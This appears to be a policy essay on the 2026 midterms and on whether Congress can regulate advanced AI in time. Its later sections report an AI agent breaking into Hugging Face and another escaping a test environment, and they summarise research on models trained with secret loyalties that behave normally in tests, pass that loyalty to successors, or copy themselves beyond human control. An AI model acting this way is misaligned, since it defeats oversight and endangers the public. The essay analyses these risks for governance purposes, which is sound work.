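In September 2026, the political scientist Frances Lee published predictions about the midterms in *Political Science Quarterly*. She called her position "falsifiable optimism" because the elections could prove it wrong. She reviewed the results in Sides's *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (2026), an interview published six days after the vote, and concluded she had been too cautious.

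| Lee's prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The president's party will suffer a normal midterm loss | Democrats gained about 45 House seats and won the Senate | Correct, though the swing was unusually large |
| Redistricting will not save the Republican majority | Republicans lost the House despite new maps | Correct, but the maps still affected many seats |
| Losers will mostly accept defeat | Trump and nearly all losing candidates did | Correct so far, in an election that was not close |

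**The midterm loss.** The president's party has lost House seats in 38 of 42 midterms since the late 1850s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gerrymandering, the Supreme Court, and the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Since 1946, the parties of presidents with approval below 50% have lost an average of 34 House seats, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Bet on Democrats' Midterm Enthusiasm* (2026). Trump's approval was in the mid to upper 30s, so Lee considers his party's losses almost exactly in line with past midterms.

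Democrats won 260 House seats and 56 Senate seats, more than the average forecast of 239 and 52 reported in *Pre-Registering My 2026 Midterms Take* (Drezner, 2026). Lee reports that they won the national popular vote by a larger margin than in any election since the 1970s. If so, their margin exceeded the roughly 12 points by which they won the House vote in 1982. They also won Senate seats in states where they had largely stopped competing, including Kansas and South Carolina.

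About 49% of eligible voters voted in 2026, according to *The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy, 2026). Midterm turnout had averaged 37% for roughly four decades after 1974. Lee ranks 2026 turnout second among midterms in more than a century, behind 2018. Kenworthy uses a lower figure for 2018 and ranks 2026 first since the 1940s.

**Redistricting.** Ten states redrew their congressional districts before the midterms, the most to do so mid-decade since the 1800s, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Who Really Won The Midterms' Gerrymandering War?* Republicans expected the redistricting to net them about ten seats. In NPR's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026), the election reformer Nick Troiano predicted the "least competitive" midterms of our lifetimes.

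Some of the maps backfired. Suppose Republicans get 60% of the vote in two districts and 36% in a third. If they redraw the lines to get 52% in all three, they win all three in a normal year. But if five points of the vote shift to the Democrats, Republicans lose all three, whereas they would have kept two under the old map. Decision Desk HQ's *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering* had argued that mapmakers could avoid this by testing their maps against bad scenarios. In North Carolina, Republicans drew a map meant to give them 11 of the 14 seats, but by Lee's count Democrats were on course to win ten, so the mapmakers evidently hadn't tested a bad enough scenario.

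The maps protected Republicans better elsewhere. The New Republic points out that most voters in Texas and Georgia backed Democrats, who won only 14 of 38 House seats in Texas and five of 14 in Georgia. It estimates that Democrats would have won 270 or 280 seats nationally under fair maps. This is a rough estimate from an opinion piece, and Democrats benefited from their own map in California, where they won 48 of 52 seats. But if it is about right, Democrats won at least ten fewer seats than they would have under fair maps. Redistricting did not prevent a landslide, but in a closer year, a party that would win 225 seats under fair maps could end up with 215 and lose the House.

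**Accepting defeat.** Political scientists use the term "loser's consent" for the willingness of losers to recognize the winner's right to govern. Before the election, Trump had suggested that he might call bad results rigged. After the election, he said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results and congratulated the Democrats. Losing candidates also conceded, and the chair of the Mississippi Republican Party promised not to deny the result of a very close Senate race.

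Concessions are better evidence for Lee's optimism than the Democratic victory is, because fewer people expected them. Suppose an optimist gave Democrats a 95% chance of winning the House and a pessimist gave them 80%. An observer who thought the two equally likely to be right should raise the chance that the optimist is right from 50% to just 54% after the victory. Langfitt reports that most experts in Bright Line Watch's pre-election survey expected prominent Republicans to deny the results. If the optimist gave widespread concessions an 80% chance and the pessimist gave them 30%, concessions alone should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 73%.

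But the size of the victory made conceding easier. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who helps run Bright Line Watch, thinks the clear result was hard to deny and recalls the phrase "too big to rig". A presidential election decided by a few thousand votes in one state would be a harder test, and Trump still claims he won in 2020. Losers can also accept the count and then try to weaken the winners. The New Republic reports that Republicans in some states are taking powers away from offices that Democrats have just won.

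### What voters were punishing

The results don't show that Americans voted to protect democracy. In exit polls, voters were unhappy with the rising cost of living and Trump's handling of the war with Iran. Nyhan concludes that they rejected Trump's management of the economy and the war far more than his attacks on democracy. Langfitt compares this with Hungary and Serbia, where ruling parties with autocratic leaders also lost power this year after failing on matters such as prices, hospitals and infrastructure.

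This fits earlier research by the political scientist Milan Svolik. His *Polarization versus Democracy* presents evidence that voters in polarized countries will put their party's interests ahead of democratic principles. Many Republicans who disliked Trump's treatment of the courts may have voted for his party anyway because they disliked the Democrats more.

If Nyhan is right, the electoral check depends partly on luck. A president who governs badly and also abuses power will probably lose support, but one who abuses power while wages rise might not. Michael McFaul (2026), a political scientist and former ambassador to Russia, offers some evidence against this. He notes that corruption was a top concern for voters and credits journalists for exposing it. Corruption is closer to an abuse of power than high grocery prices are, though people can resent it without caring much about checks and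 balances.

Like voters, courts resisted the Trump administration. Before the election, the administration tried to restrict early voting, keep some people from voting and prosecute election workers. By Kenworthy's count, courts ruled against it in all 30 cases, and many of the judges were Republican appointees. McFaul also credits the decentralized election system, because a president can't easily manipulate results when thousands of local officials count the votes. Experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch had already seen a partial recovery in July, so the evidence of improvement doesn't come entirely from the election results.

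McFaul believes that Trump's "autocratic project is now winding down". Levitsky disagrees and expects Trump to keep trying, although he thinks some Republicans will begin to break with the president. Their predictions are closer than their tone suggests, because both expect a weaker Trump. McFaul, too, thinks the damage will take years to reverse.

### Removing officials, repairing institutions and passing better laws

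Voters can remove officials in one day, and in November they replaced dozens of legislators. But Trump remains president until January 2029 unless two thirds of the Senate votes to convict him in an impeachment trial.

Repairing institutions is slower. The new majority can investigate agencies, refuse to confirm nominees and put conditions on spending. This should matter, because *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) finds that courts, legislatures and civil servants resist backsliding more successfully when the leader's party lacks a legislative majority. But Trump can veto bills that would strengthen protections for inspectors general or tighten limits on withholding money. After the *Slaughter* ruling, no ordinary law can restore the Federal Trade Commission's independence. The civil servants who left also took their experience with them.

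The reforms after Watergate suggest that larger repairs need either enough support from both parties to override a veto or a president willing to sign them. In 1974 many Republicans joined Democrats in voting for reform, and Congress overrode President Ford's veto of a stronger freedom of information law. Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on honest government, willingly signed the reforms of 1978. Without similar Republican support, the larger repairs will probably have to wait for a new president, who may by then not want to give up the power to fire commissioners at will.

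Elections are an even less direct way to get better laws. Politicians can learn from the thermostat that voters want less of what the government has been doing, but not what to put in a bill. A Democratic Congress may change the national agenda, but it would still need Republican votes to end a filibuster and more of them to override a veto. It could pass popular laws that do little or no good, and voters might then punish it in 2028 for failing to lower prices, whatever it had done to restore oversight.

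## Whether correction comes fast enough for AI

Even if American voters and legislators eventually correct their mistakes, they may correct a mistake about AI too late. Congress has regulated many dangerous technologies, but usually only after something went wrong.

### How long Congress took with earlier technologies

| Technology | Federal law | Time since wide use | Trigger | Time since trigger |
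|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged medicines | Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | More than 40 years | *The Jungle*, a novel exposing the meat industry, February 1906 | 4 months |
| Sulfa drugs | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | About 2 years | A liquid medicine kills more than 100 people, fall 1937 | About 9 months |
| Modern prescription drugs | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962 | About 20 years | News that thalidomide causes birth defects, July 1962 | 3 months |
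| Broadcast radio | Radio Act, 1927 | About 5 years | A court ruling lets stations choose their own frequencies, April 1926 | 10 months |
| Nuclear energy | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 year | The bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | 1 year |
| Social media | No general privacy law | About 18 years so far | The Cambridge Analytica data scandal, March 2018 | Almost 9 years so far |

The times since wide use began are rough, because nobody can say exactly when that was. The times since the trigger are clearer, and when Congress acted at all, it acted within about a year of the trigger.

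Congress could move that fast partly because members had usually been working on a bill for years. The 1938 law began as a bill introduced in 1933. It stalled until a Tennessee company dissolved a sulfa drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing it for safety, which was legal at the time. The new law made companies show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to keep thalidomide off the American market, so the country avoided most of the harm the drug did elsewhere.

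The table makes disasters look more effective than they are, because most of its rows are laws that passed. A scandal may lead to nothing, as with social media. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill 53 to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override their state's law. The same dispute is now holding up the FRONTIER Act.

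Draft bills on AI exist, but there has not yet been an AI disaster of this kind. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and almost five months later Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act.

### Eight days in March 2020

The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law, shows how fast Congress can move. It became law eight days after Senate Republicans published their first version. The Senate passed the final bill 96 to 0 on March 25, and two days later the House passed it and Trump signed it. During those eight days, Democrats used the filibuster to win changes, blocking cloture twice.

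Several things made this possible. The pandemic threatened every state at once, and both parties feared being blamed for doing nothing. Party leaders negotiated directly with the Treasury secretary instead of sending the bill through committees. The law mainly handed out borrowed money, so it had millions of beneficiaries and hardly any organized opponents. Existing agencies could deliver most of the aid.

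A law requiring AI tests would have few of these advantages. Its costs would fall on a handful of well-organized companies, and the government would need testing experts it doesn't yet have. A deadly AI accident could weaken the companies' resistance, but the government would still lack those experts.

Emergency laws also contain mistakes. When the CARES Act's loan fund for small businesses ran out in 13 days, the fix was easy, and Congress added more than $300 billion the following week. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but didn't end the government's bulk collection of phone records under that law until 2015.

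### A hundredfold in one Congress

AI is changing much faster than Congress usually works. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organization METR, proposed measuring AI progress by a model's time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's newest estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

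A Congress lasts two years, long enough for the length of tasks AI models can do to double almost seven times, or grow roughly a hundredfold. If the best models could do ten-hour tasks when a Congress first met, their successors could do thousand-hour tasks, about half a year of full-time work, by the time it ended.

This result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's original estimate of about seven months would give only an elevenfold increase. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data under different assumptions and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But even a 10% error would change the hundredfold increase to between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

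A hundredfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model a hundred times as useful, let alone a hundred times as dangerous. One of the original paper's main authors explained some of the reasons in a note for METR (2026). Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for work that needs 98% reliability. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be harder for people to fix. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. When METR tested models on operating a computer from what's on the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

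Models also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends imply the same success rate on tasks more than 30 times as long. Models seem especially weak on tasks where success is judged subjectively. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

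But real-world progress is still fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could manage at a given success rate roughly doubled or more in seven months.

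The danger from AI probably rises in steps. Suppose breaking into a hospital network takes a skilled attacker 20 hours. A model with a ten-hour horizon would usually fail and one with a 40-hour horizon would usually succeed, so those two doublings would matter a great deal. The next five might add little to that danger, especially if the hospital had improved its defenses by then. The hundredfold figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly a law's technical details will go out of date than to how much harm AI will do.

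The pace could increase if AI speeds up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Naam cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Congress has the same problem, since no federal law entitles it to regular reports on this.

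Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months an AI disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. If the danger is that close, no ordinary bill would pass in time, but if it is several years away, as most of the others expect, the next Congress could still act first.

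### How the window could close

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still halt frontier AI development if they decided to. He assumes they would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Rival countries would inspect each other, and people could keep using existing models. The plan focuses on training because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

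He lists 15 developments that could defeat this plan or make it much more costly, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Developers or states evade monitoring | Existing chips spread too widely to find; chip production spreads | |
| **Training limits** | | Developers train one model across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need less training |
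| **Dangerous models** | | | Someone trains one; someone releases or steals one; one operates by itself outside human control |
| **Politics** | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody can deter violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the US and China go to war | |

Governments could find most AI chips today because a few large data centers hold them and a few factories make them. Smuggling and ordinary sales are making this harder. Governments might also hide chips in military sites or stockpile them if they expected a ban.

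Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate. If training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today, training an equally capable one in two years would take about 10^26 at the slow rate and 3 × 10^23 at the fast one. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they would barely cover the model at the slow rate, and at the fast rate it would fall below the threshold by a factor of about 360.

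A developer that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to a rival country that it had destroyed every copy, because even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. If the model could acquire computers and copy itself, governments might struggle to shut it down.

The more an economy relies on AI, the more a halt would cost and the harder it would be politically. Countries may also refuse inspections, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

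Barnett's argument is strongest for released models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It is weaker as a reason to set a deadline for all AI law, because it concerns only a very demanding kind of restraint. He acknowledges that his analysis matters less for laws based on liability or company reporting. Congress could still require frontier developers to test new models in 2030 even if smugglers had scattered thousands of chips by then.

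His definition of a dangerous model is also very broad. It includes any model that could substantially help develop a catastrophically harmful one, or could be modified to do so. AI models already do a growing share of AI research, so depending on what "substantially" means, developers may already have trained such a model. The definition also leaves out whether defenders can catch up. If someone releases a model that is good at breaking into computers, software companies can use similar models to find and fix the flaws, but this wouldn't help against a model that designs a biological weapon.

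Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he recommends acting early. Uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, but a weaker reason for a full halt, which would give governments broad powers to monitor computers and researchers. An administration that abused those powers might be hard to remove. Barnett's more modest immediate proposals are for governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require developers to report new capabilities and begin talks with China. Congress may soon adopt some of these measures through the chip bills in the draft defense act.

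### What can be repaired afterward

Self-correction works much better for mistakes that can be repaired. If a law sets too short a reporting deadline or too low a fine, Congress can amend it. If an employer's AI system wrongly rejects applicants, a court can order compensation. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did within hours when the government restricted Fable 5.

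Nobody can bring back people killed in an accident or recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. In 1937, inspectors tracked down almost all of the roughly 240 gallons of a poisonous medicine, so about a hundred people died rather than thousands. The recall worked because each bottle was in one place and finding it removed the danger.

Some mistakes can be reversed in principle but may be hard to reverse in practice. Congress can repeal a surveillance law, but officials who have used it to weaken their opponents may prevent the repeal. Companies can rehire workers they replaced with AI, but the workers may have lost their skills or left the field.

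This gives Congress a reason to act before it is certain. Suppose a testing law would cost $1 billion a year and Congress could repeal it after two years. If the law had a 2% chance of preventing a $200 billion disaster in that time, its expected benefit would be $4 billion, twice its cost. But if the chance were only 0.5%, the expected benefit would be $1 billion, half its cost. Caution can also do permanent harm. If a rule delays a medicine that AI helped discover, some patients will die before they can take it.

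### Whether AI could help Congress keep up

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, hopes AI will make government smarter and more responsive. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he imagines AI systems that help officials find problems and understand data. Citizens would have AI delegates to follow public meetings, track their representatives and file comments for them. He says a congressman told him that Claude was invaluable for outlining legislation.

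AI could help most where Congress lacks staff. With it, a member's office could compare a 269-page draft with existing state laws in an afternoon, and an oversight committee could search a million agency emails for signs of favoritism. But AI bills mainly lack votes, and drafting them faster wouldn't change that. AI might suggest a compromise on preemption that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors hadn't considered, but as Hall recognizes, intelligence can't resolve conflicts over values.

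Hall's own experiments show some of the difficulties. He gave a group of AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, but they accomplished almost nothing of substance. He also found that agents' stated political views could drift as they worked and that small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse their voting recommendations. Hall, who discloses that he advises Meta and the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, considers these solvable design problems.

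AI can also overwhelm the people who make rules. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments generated by CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to Government Technology. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) reports that when staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written the comments.

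The Los Angeles Times concluded that the flood of comments "almost certainly" influenced the decision, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* That is plausible, because one changed vote would have produced a tie. But opponents, including a gas utility, also ran a conventional campaign against the rules, and it's impossible to tell from three denials how many of the 20,000 comments were fake.

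Such floods can cause delays even if every comment is genuine. An official who spent five minutes on each of 20,000 comments would need about 42 weeks of full-time work. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, point out that the effort of writing comments used to keep their number manageable, and that agencies often have a legal duty to process what they receive. An agency could use AI to sort the comments, but a filter strict enough to stop the flood would also reject comments from some real citizens.

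Congress has no duty to answer its mail, so a flood of messages would probably slow Congress less than it would slow an agency. The messages could still mislead members about what their constituents want.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that agencies let people vote on short statements instead of submitting unlimited text, or consult randomly selected panels of citizens. Both methods require agencies to reliably confirm that each participant is a real person. An agency writing rules for frontier developers would need to set up these checks before inviting comments, because the companies it regulates would have the best tools for generating comments.

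## What follows for governing advanced AI

People who broadly agree about Congress's weaknesses draw different conclusions about how to govern AI. Some want a federal law as soon as possible, while others would rather rely on courts, private regulators, democratic reform or agreements between countries.

### Pass a federal law now

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is one of the most prominent people asking Congress to act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called in a November essay for mandatory testing by the government or by organizations it licenses. He also wanted evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies and a power to block models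 whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities.

The best reason to hurry is that public attention may not last. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes how anger about data centers merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. The resulting coalition could easily split, because a voter worried about electricity bills may not care how the government tests a model. If Congress passed a law before that happened, gridlock would help protect it from repeal.

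Gridlock would also make a badly written law hard to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI, the federal testing center, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI can finish two evaluations in that time, and five developers each submit a model at the same time. Three of the five models could be released before CAISI finished evaluating them, even though the law requires testing.

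Companies might also comply only on paper. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and has a separate one of its own.

The case for acting now is therefore strongest for duties that would be useful even in a flawed law, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Congress would learn from the incident reports what a stronger law should contain. The case for acting now on licensing is weaker, because a bad licensing system could entrench a few companies for years.

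### Rely on liability and the courts

Under tort law, courts can already make developers pay for harm they carelessly cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts could do much more. He would hold developers responsible for certain dangerous harms even if nobody could prove carelessness, and require them to carry insurance so that insurers had a reason to inspect their work.

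Weil's most original idea is for courts to charge AI developers for the risk of a disaster too large for any company to pay for, whenever the same unsafe practice causes a smaller accident. Otherwise, a developer that expects the disaster to bankrupt it has no financial reason to care how large the disaster is. Suppose an unsafe practice causes one $1 trillion disaster for every 1,000 smaller accidents, each of which does $50 million of damage. Spread over those accidents, the disaster's cost comes to $1 billion each, so the developer would owe $1.05 billion per accident instead of $50 million.

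This approach suits a slow Congress because judges can start without a new statute, and nobody in government has to know in advance how to make a model safe. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the harm done, and in the example they are 20 times the harm. A court might also count the potential harm, but a developer could spend years appealing.

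Liability also works only if somebody is hurt, the victim can trace the harm to a particular model, and the company survives to pay. It does little about harm caused by the government, which is often immune from such suits. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it can't ensure safety on its own, according to thezvi, who agrees. He also says that a company shouldn't escape liability just because it complied with an AI law. That seems right, because a company that knows of a danger the rules missed should still have a reason to fix it.

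### Use private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed dividing the work differently in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licenses of those that failed.

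Dean Ball's version, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is voluntary. A developer certified by an approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This gives companies a reason to take part, and legislators who dislike mandates could vote for it. But that protection also removes a reason to prevent misuse, so the public would gain only if certification required more precautions than the threat of lawsuits would have prompted.

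Private regulators could hire experts at market salaries and change their methods without waiting for Congress. They would be most useful if officials could tell good regulators from bad ones, which is hard when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator would have about a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one about 90%. The government would probably have to inspect the regulators' methods instead of judging them by their results, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped not to need.

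The market would also be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so a regulator that annoyed one could lose a fifth of its potential customers. The institute suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent with so few developers. Private regulation is probably better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI than to the handful that build the most powerful models.

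### Repair democracy first

Laura MacCleery comes closest to saying that American democracy has to recover before AI law can work. She calls the weakness of AI policy the predictable result of a long campaign to dismantle the means of governing. She thinks Biden's executive action on AI was a decent start but "written in sand", and that it took time and political capital that could have gone into legislation.

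If she is right about the cause, a law written today would mostly serve the companies that helped write it. Limits on campaign money or fairer election districts might improve hundreds of later laws, including laws on AI.

Timing is the main difficulty. Under the Supreme Court's rulings on campaign money, strict spending limits would be possible only if the Court reversed itself or the Constitution were amended. An amendment needs two thirds of both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Reformers who wanted voters to elect senators needed two decades to get their amendment through Congress, and AI may change radically in much less time.

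MacCleery wants AI rules modeled on car safety, where regulators in the 1960s stopped blaming drivers and began requiring cars that protected people in a crash. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the standard, and regulators could raise it as the technology improved. She doesn't propose waiting to regulate AI, so her argument is a better reason to prefer AI laws that also strengthen public oversight than to put off AI laws.

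### Seek international rules

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* notes that the group's plan includes elaborate ways to stop countries from cheating. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, and a joint pause would address that problem, which no American law can solve.

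Many people in the industry share part of this view. In July 2026, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Their request is much easier to grant than the pause, because ways of monitoring chips would be useful even if no one ever agreed to stop.

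The US and Chinese governments have shown little interest in slowing AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". A Semafor writer compares the AI Futures Project's plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

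An international agreement would also depend on American politics. Ratifying a treaty takes the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote, the same share the Senate needs to override a veto. A president could sign a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could abandon it. Either way, the government would still need legal authority to make American companies comply.

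### What company promises are worth

On November 30, 2026, the two leading American developers announced new limits on themselves. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits human values and intentions. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes later models more capable.

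OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It also doesn't set a penalty for violations or name anyone to check compliance.

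The companies mostly enforce these commitments themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay because nobody else saw the original schedule and the company decides when its safety work is finished. The article still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one to investors in October, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

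Other laws can punish a false promise in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. But these laws mainly enforce honesty, so if Anthropic announced that it was ending the 14-day wait, it would probably break none of them.

The restraint may still be real. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is little evidence of how much the delay hurts the company, because index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the delay.

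Competition will probably determine how long such promises last. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion next year if both waited. If only one rushed, it would earn $14 billion and the other $5 billion. If both rushed, each would earn $8 billion. Each company therefore earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both waited. A $5 billion fine for rushing would make waiting the more profitable choice, and only a government can impose one.

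In *Two former OpenAI board members say AI firms can’t be left to govern themselves*, Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Altman says companies shouldn't wait for a law before acting, but he welcomes a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

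Company commitments may be most valuable as trials for a later law. Anthropic can learn the drawbacks of a 14-day wait before Congress considers the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone. Both companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. thezvi reports that these evaluators haven't received the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A law on embedded evaluators would have to settle the conflict between access and trade secrets in advance.

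### When the regulator is the danger

A government strong enough to stop an AI company can also use that strength for its own purposes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam made this objection to Amodei's November essay. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

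Keeping the government weak would leave a few companies to decide which AI systems to build and whom to sell them to. If one company gained a large lead, it might become as hard to restrain as a bad president. The problem is how to create powers that are strong enough for an emergency but hard for officials or companies to misuse.

The most detailed account of the worst case is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought. It begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey them and civil servants to carry out their orders, so a coup can fail if enough of these people refuse.

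AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might not refuse illegal orders. A president could insist that military robots and government AI systems follow his orders above all others, perhaps in the name of efficiency. If enough of the army consisted of such machines, he could use them to seize power. He might not need the army, because AI systems in civilian agencies could help him watch opponents, spread propaganda and choose whom to prosecute, and he could dismantle the checks on his power one at a time.

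The loyalty might also be secret. Someone senior at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests while serving that person's interests. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A military that bought these systems might not notice the loyalty until it had deployed them throughout its forces. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the plotters wouldn't need to control every weapon.

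A small group could also gain an advantage from exclusive access to a powerful model. Suppose an unreleased model can plan operations and break into computers as well as a good human expert, and its developer has enough chips to run 100,000 copies. Whoever controls those copies can do the work of a large expert staff without relying on people who might leak the plans, resign or consult a lawyer. The company's leaders could use the model themselves or offer it to a president who wanted to stay in office.

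The argument depends on AI becoming more capable, because today's AI can't replace an army or run a government. Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, and rival officials, courts or companies with their own AI might stop one. But developers are trying to build the abilities each step requires, for ordinary commercial and military reasons. The safeguards would be much harder to add once a leader controlled the systems, so it makes sense to prepare them early.

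Davidson and his co-authors recommend several limits on how governments use AI:

- Government AI systems should follow the law and should not serve partisan interests.
- The military should buy AI systems from more than one supplier.
- No single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.
- Governments should avoid merging frontier development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

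They also want developers to test for secret loyalties and to secure models even against their own executives. They recommend giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems, so that no group has sole access. This conflicts to some extent with keeping dangerous models away from criminals, because each additional group is another possible source of a leak. Giving access to Congress, the courts and a few approved auditors would probably be a reasonable compromise.

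A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would also conflict with the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of supply chain risk in the Anthropic case, so Congress would probably have to state clearly that refusing an unlawful order does not make a system a security risk.

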